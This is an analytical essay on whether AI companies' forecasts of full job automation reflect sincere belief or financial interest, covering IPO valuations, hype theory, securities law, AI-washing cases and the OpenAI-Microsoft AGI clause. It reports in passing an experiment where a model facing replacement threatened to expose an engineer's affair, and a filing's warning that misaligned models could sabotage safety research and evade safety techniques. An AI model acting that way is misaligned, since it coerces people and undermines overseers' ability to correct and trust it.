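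SpaceX went public in June at $1.8 trillion, was worth $2.7 trillion about a week later, and had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by November. No change in what Grok could do would explain a 50% rise in a week. Anthropic lost about $260 billion in value between its first trade and the close that day. Only about 5% of its shares were on sale, so the price at any moment depended on a small number of very keen buyers.

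Over longer periods, Anthropic's valuation has roughly followed its sales. In May, investors valued it at $965 billion when its annualized revenue was $47 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). That is about 21 times sales, compared with 26 times at the first day's close. After growth slowed in the third quarter, the expected offering value fell from $2 trillion to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Amodei made much the same predictions about AI all year.

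The fall in AI shares this autumn was much larger. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

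None of these worries was that AI had stopped improving. In the same two months that the Nasdaq fell, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and found the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices.

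## What the claim does for those who make it, and how far to trust them

On 12 February 2026, weeks after Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $380 billion, 27 times its annualized revenue. ION Analytics, in *Anthropic's white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre*, called the warning a "terrific sales pitch". To raise money, Anthropic didn't need Claude to be able to replace lawyers and consultants yet, as long as enough investors believed that it might or thought that other investors believed it.

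The same article shows how the warning makes Anthropic's revenue goal look easier to reach. To meet its 2027 goal, then $55 billion, Anthropic would have needed almost 9% of the $636 billion market for AI software, where it competes with Microsoft and Google, but less than 1% of the $7.4 trillion professional services industry if its AI replaced those services. The goal turned out to be modest. Anthropic had aimed for $18 billion in 2026 and took in about $33 billion in the first nine months, so the February investors did very well whether or not Amodei is right about jobs.

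### What developers gain from the claim

The claim's most obvious use is raising money, but it also helps with recruiting. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which look more valuable to an applicant who expects the company's AI to do much of the world's work. Other applicants come because they fear the technology and want careful people to build it. The claim can appeal to all three groups that Nolan (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*: true believers, people hoping to profit from the share sale, and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour.

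Fear can also help sell the product. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, that if AI models are dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. In a bad year, a firm will be more reluctant to cancel its defence against hackers than a handy writing tool. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) more broadly accuses insiders who warn of extinction of promoting their own work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, agrees that such warnings advertise the technology's power.

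Developers also use the claim to influence regulation. In June Anthropic published an essay arguing that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development. 龙 reports in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* that critics saw an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules that suit it and hold back its competitors, especially those that give their models away. In July staff of the main Western laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, in a signed statement that Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reproduces in his newsletter. People can also use the same expectation to argue against any rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to transform the world too, but concludes that any delay will cause deaths.

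Some warnings are meant for politicians and the public. In 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which its model, facing replacement at a fictional company, threatened to expose an engineer's affair. A member of the team later said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An experiment can be both memorable and sound. But researchers who look for a striking case will find one more often than it occurs in ordinary use, so the result shows that a model can behave this way without showing how often it does.

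### Fictional expectations and deep hype

Investors can't calculate the odds of a particular economy in 2040 from past cases, because there are none, but they still have to decide what to do with their money. In his 2016 book *Imagined Futures*, the German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that they settle on a picture of the future and act as if it were going to happen. He calls such pictures "fictional expectations", though they may come true. A business plan for a bakery is fictional in this sense until the bakery opens.

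Shared expectations also help people coordinate. A chipmaker builds a factory because it expects someone to build data centres, and a power company adds capacity because it expects both to be built. Beckert's idea explains how AI developers can raise huge sums for something that doesn't exist yet. But it doesn't help in judging whether AI will do all human work, since people can coordinate around a bad forecast as well as a good one.

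*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) builds on Beckert and distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which is a burst of excitement about a product that soon either works or disappoints. Deep hype is a promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time, and it is "nearly impossible to verify in the present". A narrow promise is risky for whoever makes it. If insulin hadn't controlled diabetes, its makers could hardly have said it was really for something else, but the promoters of a vaguely defined technology can change the promise and carry on.

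Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain excitement about AGI. Four concern the technology: what it is, what it will be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Several of the examples come from Altman, who has said that after AGI the world will go on "in mostly the same way" and has also promised investors that their returns will come once it exists. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers a remedy for a problem he is helping to create, by giving people a way to share in and govern an economy full of AI.

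The evidence is a selection of statements and documents by well-known people. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't explain how he chose them, and he didn't ask any investors whether the statements had influenced them. He calls the paper theoretical, which is fair. He also places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing, although by the dates he gives, the letter came almost two months before the hearing.

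His theory also fits too many observations. He counts near dates as deep hype because they create urgency, and he counts distant dates because nobody can check them. Hopeful and fearful predictions both count too, and it is hard to think of anything a developer could say about AGI that would be evidence against the theory. One of his own examples doesn't fit well. In 2011 DeepMind's Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, which is a specific forecast whose date is now two years away.

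Belsunces Gonçalves assumes at several points that AGI isn't technically feasible. If it is feasible, some of what he calls hype was forecasting. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, leaves more room for that possibility. It finds inflated valuations and companies that use "AI" as a label, but also real breakthroughs and substantial revenue. Some people CFG interviewed use "AI hype" to mean overpriced start-ups, while others mean exaggerated timelines, so two people can both complain about hype and still disagree about the technology.

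### Whether talk of AGI protects companies from scrutiny

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, worries more about politics than share prices. In 2025 it called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that is supposed to solve everything takes priority over any particular problem. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres on the grounds that people won't organise to stop climate change, while AGI might find an answer.

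According to the institute, the claim gives governments an excuse to ignore the AI already in use, on the grounds that something much bigger is coming. The institute says it also keeps money flowing into computing power and data, which a few large companies already control, and lets experts in AI displace people who know the work. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools, but a debate about the end of work leaves both out. The institute thinks warnings of extinction make this worse, since they also present AI as all-powerful.

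Nurses have a good case for being consulted whether AGI is three years away or impossible. But the institute's reply to Schmidt partly depends on a forecast. If AGI were near and could produce cheap clean energy, building data centres for it might be a reasonable gamble.

On the forecast itself, the institute relies heavily on a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That question leaves out new approaches, which developers also work on. The institute also wrote of the "shallowness" of existing models and cited scholars who think AI can only remix what people have made. The latter view is hard to maintain after this year's mathematical proofs, at least one of which uses a completely new construction.

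Talk of AGI does not always keep regulators away, either. Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for new AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The institute could answer, probably correctly, that such laws are about future models and would not help a nurse whose hospital has just bought bad software.

### How a prediction can help to fulfil itself

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour can ruin a healthy bank. Depositors who hear that the bank is failing take out their money, which makes it fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Predictions about AI can work similarly, because better models usually need more computing power, and someone has to pay for it years before it earns anything. Investors who expect AGI provide the money, developers use it to train better models, and more investors then come to expect AGI.

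Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 billion of spending gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 and $1 trillion gives 25%. Suppose also that investors put in $100 billion if developers forecast 10%, and $1 trillion if they forecast 25%. Either forecast becomes accurate once investors act on it, so an honest developer could choose either and has a strong incentive to choose the higher one. But if developers forecast 60% and investors again put in $1 trillion, the forecast is too high, because the chance is still 25%.

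Money can't make up for missing ideas. In the 1980s the US government spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce broad advances in AI but, according to the AI Now Institute, failed to meet its own goals. Spending in this decade has brought much better results in mathematics and programming. It is uncertain whether it will do the same in plumbing and management, and investors' confidence doesn't settle the question.

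A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts, since voters who believe that AI will take every job may elect a government that stops it from doing so. But a warning meant to slow development can speed it up. 龙 quotes a market commentator who thought Anthropic's June essay would encourage every country to invest in AI.

### Tao Lin's interview

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told the nonprofit Palisade Research that it was "very likely that pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". He expected people to lose their jobs, move briefly to other occupations, and then depend on the state with no hope of finding work again. IT之家's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026) dates the interview to 15 November, four days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

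Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable" After Its IPO*, asks who benefits from such quotes and answers "Lin, for starters." Anthropic gives its staff equity that converts into ordinary shares. If investors think the company's AI is more powerful, more of them want the shares, and staff become richer. Lin probably owns shares, but Wilkins acknowledges that Anthropic's filings don't list individual employees' holdings, so we don't know how many. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, also thinks that such talk makes AI seem more powerful than it is. He adds that AI can take a worker's job without being better at it, as long as it is good and cheap enough for a manager to decide that the change is profitable.

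Wilkins exaggerated the forecast by writing that Lin expected all this "in a span of mere months". Lin expected AI to match the best human experts in almost every field, including programming, film-making and politics, by about the end of 2027, but he thought mass unemployment that year very unlikely. According to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026), he said that companies would first have to design better robots and then make billions of them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) included the word "eventually" in its opening sentence, but its summary for search engines combined the two predictions.

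The charge that Lin was thinking of his shares is weaker than it looks. If he owns $5 million worth, which is a guess, the interview would have had to raise Anthropic's value by 0.1%, or about $1.75 billion, to earn him $5,000. An hour's conversation on a nonprofit's YouTube channel is unlikely to do that, and employees usually have to wait months after a share sale before they can sell. The timing is also less clear than it seems. Lin said that expert-level AI was about 1.3 years away, which means March 2028 if counted from 15 November, but the end of 2027 if counted from September. He may have been rounding, or Palisade may have recorded the conversation well before releasing it.

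Lin also said that AI companies should slow their research to a quarter of its current pace, which is an odd thing to tell people who are about to pay for rapid growth. If Anthropic alone slowed down, its rivals would overtake it and its shares would presumably fall. If every company slowed down, Anthropic might keep its lead and spend less on new models, so the proposal isn't proof of selflessness.

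Lin probably meant what he said, but his sincerity makes the forecast only a little more credible, because he gave no date for the end of employment and no evidence that outsiders could check. His date for expert-level AI has some independent support. According to Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI, gives such systems a 35% to 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Tadepalli disagrees because this estimate draws on METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up. That finding concerns the automation of AI research and doesn't establish how quickly AI would then learn everything else.

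### Replies to the charge of self-interest

Amodei answers the charge with his own history. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research, and that he was working on its risks by 2016. This was long before Anthropic existed, so shares in the company can't have caused a belief he already held.

Amodei's reply helps answer the accusation that he made the story up to sell shares, but it gives less support to the story itself. People who expect AI to transform the world are the ones who start AI companies, so the heads of those companies would hold that belief even if it were wrong. Amodei's early views were also narrower than his present ones. The main example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper he links to, is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, and that example doesn't require AI to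 be better than people at essentially everything.

People with less to gain say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has since warned that it may surpass people and escape their control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. (OpenAI later let former staff keep theirs.) In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), his colleagues call for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, which people trying to help AI companies sell shares would be unlikely to do.

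Hinton and the AI Futures Project are the best witnesses for the developers' sincerity, but they have interests of their own. Hinton spent his career on neural networks and might overrate them, as he seems to have done when comparing them with radiologists. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario of very rapid progress and would lose some of its reputation if progress were slow. Neither has special knowledge of nursing or construction, which a claim about all work also covers.

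A third reply is that frightening people is bad for business. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some shareholders fear the White House could respond by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute theirs. Protesters left messages outside Anthropic's headquarters before the share sale, and *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports on a petition against the sale. Nolan reports that Anthropic has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. In September, Amodei (2026) complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that such warnings get Anthropic accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

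So far the warnings seem to have done the companies little harm. When Peck asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, an analyst at the rating agency S&P said "No." AFP's *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026) appeared after an employee had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Two months later the company completed the largest share sale ever, with risk warnings in the prospectus. Singh even told Peck that a company wants this kind of attention while it is presenting itself to investors. A warning that does the speaker little harm is weak evidence of sincerity, though a speaker who expected worse consequences deserves some credit for giving it.

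Sceptics have interests as well. Futurism, which published Wilkins's article, attracts readers with frequent hostile headlines about Anthropic. Jacobin is a socialist magazine, and the AI Now Institute campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies. University researchers who can't afford to train the largest models have reason to hope that size isn't what matters most. Very few opinions about AI come from people with no financial or professional interest in it, so having such an interest isn't enough reason to dismiss someone's opinion.

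### Researchers in companies and universities

If owning shares distorted people's judgement, shareholders should forecast faster progress than other people. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 long interviews, seems to find this. It reports an "epistemic divide". Researchers at the leading companies often discussed with colleagues how AI might improve itself, with their superiors' encouragement, while academics were consistently sceptical.

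Owning shares could explain the divide, but company researchers also see unreleased models and work among people who take rapid progress for granted. The study mentions both explanations, but its 25 interviews can't show which explanation matters most.

Larger surveys give a different result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. "Industry" covers many people outside the leading laboratories, so a gap between those laboratories and universities could still exist. But if working in the AI business had a large effect on forecasts, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

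According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the company heads' warnings. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average chance of 14% to a much more dramatic scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and acts like a very capable chief executive, and robots do chores in any home faster than people. Most economists don't own AI companies, but they still considered this scenario a real possibility.

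Chief executives have the most to gain from high expectations and also the best view of what is coming, and either could explain why their expectations differ from the panel's. Recent results in mathematics were closer to what the executives expected, which slightly favours the explanation that they are better informed. Outsiders can't examine the rest of the evidence because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the most informative data on AI's part in AI research belong to the companies. What is public comes largely from staff with a reason to emphasise it. In Anthropic's June essay, for example, employees estimated that the latest model had made them about four times as productive. METR, an outside assessor, later estimated that the speed-up on well-defined research was about twofold. The two figures measure different things and may both be right, but the employees were assessing their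 own productivity.

### What a motive does to the evidence

A claim is less informative when the person making it has a strong motive to do so, because they would probably say the same thing whether or not it was true. The motive can't make the claim false, though, just as a dentist who earns money from fillings may still be right that a tooth needs one.

Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let p be the reader's estimate before hearing the speaker, a the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and b the chance that they would make it if it were false. After hearing it, the reader's estimate should be

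p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose, with made-up percentages, that a reader gives the full-automation claim a 30% chance of being true. The head of an AI company might make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false, so hearing it from them should raise the reader's estimate to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56), or about 34%. Someone with less at stake might make it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, so hearing it from them should raise the estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. The second increase is more than six times as large as the first.

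| Speaker | Reader's estimate if they make the claim | Reader's estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Would say it 95% of the time if true, 80% if false | 34% | 10% |
| Would say it 60% of the time if true, 20% if false | 56% | 18% |

The last column shows that people with a strong motive are most informative when they decline to say what would benefit them. In January Hassabis said that existing systems were nowhere near AGI, despite having strong commercial reasons to sound optimistic. His statement deserved more attention than another announcement that AGI was close, although he was also contradicting a rival.

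An honest speaker's claim is evidence only if they would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. An honest person who knows nothing about AI would make it equally often either way, so a reader should ignore them. An insider with shares may still shift a reader's estimate by a few percentage points. The most useful speakers know a good deal about AI and gain little from making the claim, such as former employees who gave something up to speak.

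Hearing the claim from more people adds less evidence when those people influence one another. Suppose a reader raises their estimate from 30% to 34% after hearing the claim from one company leader. If ten leaders had each reached the conclusion independently, and each counted as much as the first, the estimate would rise to about 70%. But the leaders of AI companies read each other's essays, hire each other's staff and raise money from the same investors. If nine of them are only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 34%.

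## What companies say when the law holds them to it

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares at $83 in November can sue the company if its prospectus contained a false statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can prove that they checked it carefully.

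Damages depend on how far the shares fall, measured from the offering price or the price the investor paid, whichever is lower. An investor who sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share, whether they bought at the $83 offering price or at the first day's closing price of $97.17. Anthropic can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall. With 980 million shares sold, the most it could owe is about $81 billion, roughly what the sale raised.

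Investors can also sue over interviews and essays, but they have to prove more. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a buyer must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule applies to private as well as listed companies, and to podcasts as well as prospectuses. During a share sale, an interview can become part of the offer. *Playboy* published a conversation with Google's founders shortly before Google went public in 2004, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

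Buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue under section 11, and at most five years from the statement to sue for fraud. If a company exaggerated in 2026 what AI would do by 2040, buyers would find out too late to sue.

### How courts treat a prediction

"Our AI will do all human work" is a statement about the future, and a 1995 American statute protects many such statements. A listed company that labels a prediction as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings can't lose a private lawsuit over it. Even without such warnings, an investor who sues has to prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, presumably because investors know least about a company that has never reported to them. The statute would therefore not have protected the same sentence in Anthropic's prospectus, though it could protect it in the company's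 first quarterly report.

Judges have developed a weaker protection for forecasts that come with specific warnings, and it does apply to a first share sale. In 1988 Donald Trump's company sold $675 million of bonds to pay for the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City, and wrote in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to cover its debts. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 1993 because the prospectus had also warned them that the casino was unfinished, had no record of earnings and might not make enough money. General warnings that any investment can fail would not have been enough.

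Courts also dismiss cases over "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2024 a New York judge ruled that Musk's posts about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin were puffery, including one that called it the future currency of Earth. "AI will change everything" would be equally safe. "All human work" is harder to classify because it sounds like a slogan but has a literal meaning. A company that put a date and a revenue forecast next to it would have trouble calling it a slogan afterwards.

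The Supreme Court set out the test for companies' statements of opinion in 2015, in a case about Omnicare, a supplier of medicines to nursing homes. Before a share sale, Omnicare wrote that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The justices held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong. Investors can win if the company didn't hold the opinion, if it backed the opinion with a false fact, or if it left out something about the opinion's basis that a reasonable reader would have needed. Justice Elena Kagan's example of such an omission was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but doesn't disclose that it never consulted a lawyer.

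Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus, "We believe our AI will do all human work." Buyers would have a case if the chief executive had told the board that it never would, or if the company had added "because it already does most of our customers' office work" and that was untrue. They might also have a case if the company had not disclosed a report from its own robotics team that their methods would never work outside a laboratory. Disagreement among outside experts would not be enough, since Kagan wrote that investors know opinions often rest on weighing competing facts.

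| Statement in a prospectus | Likely treatment | When a buyer could win |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI does 90% of a bookkeeper's tasks today" | Fact | It is false, even by honest mistake |
| "We believe our AI will do all human work" | Opinion about the future | The company doesn't believe it, supports it with a false fact, or hides what it knows against it |
| "Our AI will change work for ever" | Puffery | Almost never |

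A forecaster needs a date, a standard and a probability to score a prediction. Those details would also help an investor sue, so a company's lawyers have a good reason to take them out.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its leaders' essays

Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus describe what could go wrong, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the one in Meta's IPO prospectus. Specific warnings protect a company in court, so the length is poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is. The law also discourages companies from overstating their prospects.

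Anthropic's statements about its own use of AI are more informative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company tells investors its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

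Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The plan is bold, but it concerns one kind of work, and a company that says it needs to do something to survive hasn't promised to achieve it.

Anthropic's leaders are more specific elsewhere. In May, Jack Clark put the odds above 60% that AI would train its own successor from start to finish before 2029, Axios reported. In June, he and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

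| Subject | Outside the prospectus | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| AI that builds its successor | Clark: over 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Anthropic will fall behind its rivals without it |
| Code that Claude writes | Clark and Favaro: more than 80% | "a large and growing share" |
| Danger to humanity | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys it | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
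| Jobs | Amodei: AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | AI could "concentrate power and wealth" |

The passages from the prospectus have no dates or percentages, so a buyer who wants to hold Anthropic to the 60% or the 80% will get little help from them. The omission doesn't show that Amodei and Clark doubt their forecasts, since a careful lawyer would prefer vague wording either way.

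Amodei's estimate of the danger would greatly affect any valuation. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. For shareholders of a company valued at $1.75 trillion, a 10% to 25% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $175 billion to about $440 billion. But nobody could sue if AI did destroy humanity, and investors could hardly complain that he had hidden the figure, because he gave it in public.

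Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. Both judgements are reasonable, because the filing is more candid than other companies' prospectuses but more subdued than Amodei's essays. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to everyone else. A prospectus is a poor place to look for those risks, because its purpose is to tell buyers how they might lose money.

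Some of the more ordinary warnings describe what would happen if AI proved less useful than Anthropic expects. The company has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, but its customers can cut their use quickly. If it overestimates demand, it will pay for idle machines. Missing certain payments could also put it in default on other agreements, allowing lenders to demand early repayment. All of this could happen even if AI kept improving, for example if customers took five years longer than planned to hand over their work.

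Anthropic also tells investors that it may not always put their profits first. It states on the covers of the October prospectus and of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, that it is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A shareholder who later complained that Anthropic had slowed down for safety would have a weak case. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone and wants any such limits to apply to the whole industry.

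A company has to be much more exact about the past than about the future, as Anthropic's early November amendment shows. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 11%, which on revenue of $16.8 billion would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing, which also added text on AI safety, gave revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Both figures may be correct, because "adjusted" profits leave out some costs. Investors could check the loss against the company's accounts, which nobody can do with a forecast for 2028.

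The SEC doesn't vouch for the claims in a prospectus. Its staff review the document before the sale and can ask a company to support a claim, such as the size of its market, or delete it. But Anthropic must state on the cover that the agency has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC publishes its letters to a company no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes a review, so any questions it asked Anthropic about AI will appear in mid-December at the earliest.

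### Companies that claimed too much for AI they already had

"AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a company uses or what its AI can do. The SEC settled its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024, both against small investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had never built that capability. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. They paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

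The next two cases are closer to the full-automation claim because both companies said they had replaced human workers at one task. Presto Automation sold a voice assistant for taking drive-through orders. It claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the great majority of orders. For a time, the product also used another company's speech recognition. The SEC settled with Presto in January 2025 and imposed no fine, partly because Presto was short of money.

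Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases at almost any online shop without human help. According to the prosecutors, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and workers in the Philippines and Romania entered the orders by hand.

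An investigator can count how many orders Presto's system took without human help, but nobody can yet check a forecast of how many jobs AI will do in 2040. If Saniger had told investors only that Nate *would* automate nearly all purchases within three years, prosecutors would have needed evidence that he didn't believe it or had hidden reasons to doubt it. They might have found some, since he presumably knew that people were entering the orders, but the case would have been harder to prove.

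A prediction can still be fraudulent. Theranos, a blood-testing company, told investors that it would take in more than $100 million in revenue in 2014. According to the SEC, it took in little more than $100,000. The company's leaders could see its actual sales when they made the forecast, and the forecast could be checked within a year. The AI developers' claim about all human work has no deadline, and the leading companies have AI that works, so a regulator has much less to catch. The shortage of cases against them is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts are sound.

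### AGI in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

When a contract depends on a definition of AGI, the other company loses money if the definition is wrong. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that beats people at most economically valuable work, which was too loose for a clause with so much money at stake.

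By 2023 the companies had reportedly added a financial condition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report in The Information that AGI had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum returns OpenAI owed its early investors. At the time, OpenAI didn't expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

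The $100 billion makes more sense as the amount needed to pay investors than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the condition stopped it from declaring AGI and cutting Microsoft off before its systems could earn enough to pay them in full. A system only had to be *able* to generate the money, though, and people could honestly disagree for years about whether it was.

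In October 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. In its summary of the deal, Microsoft (2025) gives no standard for the panel to apply, but it does describe what depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
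- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could be the judge. Both chief executives had already dismissed the idea behind the clause. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in February that claiming such a milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", as The Decoder noted.

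On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped making their financial terms depend on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

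Just over four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era without defining the term, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had strong reason to dispute it. By September, OpenAI was free to call its model AGI. The timing proves little about Brockman's sincerity, because GPT-6 Astra came out after April and may have changed his mind.

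Giving up the clause doesn't show that either company stopped expecting AGI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it would still profit from a breakthrough as a shareholder. Both companies also avoided a lawsuit over the definition of AGI that could have been extremely expensive. If OpenAI builds AI in 2028 that can do all human work, it will still owe Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until the payments reach the cap or 2030 ends.

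## How to separate the capability forecast from the investment thesis

OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI out of their financial terms in April. An investor can make a similar separation on hearing a sentence such as "AI will do all human work, so the market is $30 trillion and our shares are cheap." Nobody has used exactly those words, but several pitches come close. The sentence depends on five claims:

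1. AI will be able to do the work.
2. Employers and other buyers will use it for that work.
3. They will pay a certain fraction of the wages it replaces.
4. This company will make a certain share of the sales.
5. The shares cost less than the resulting profits are worth.

Claim 1 is the capability forecast, and nobody can test it unless it includes a date, a standard and a probability. The investment thesis also depends on the other four claims. Evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the next. For example, if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be evidence of what AI can do, but not of what an insurance company will pay for AI.

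| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
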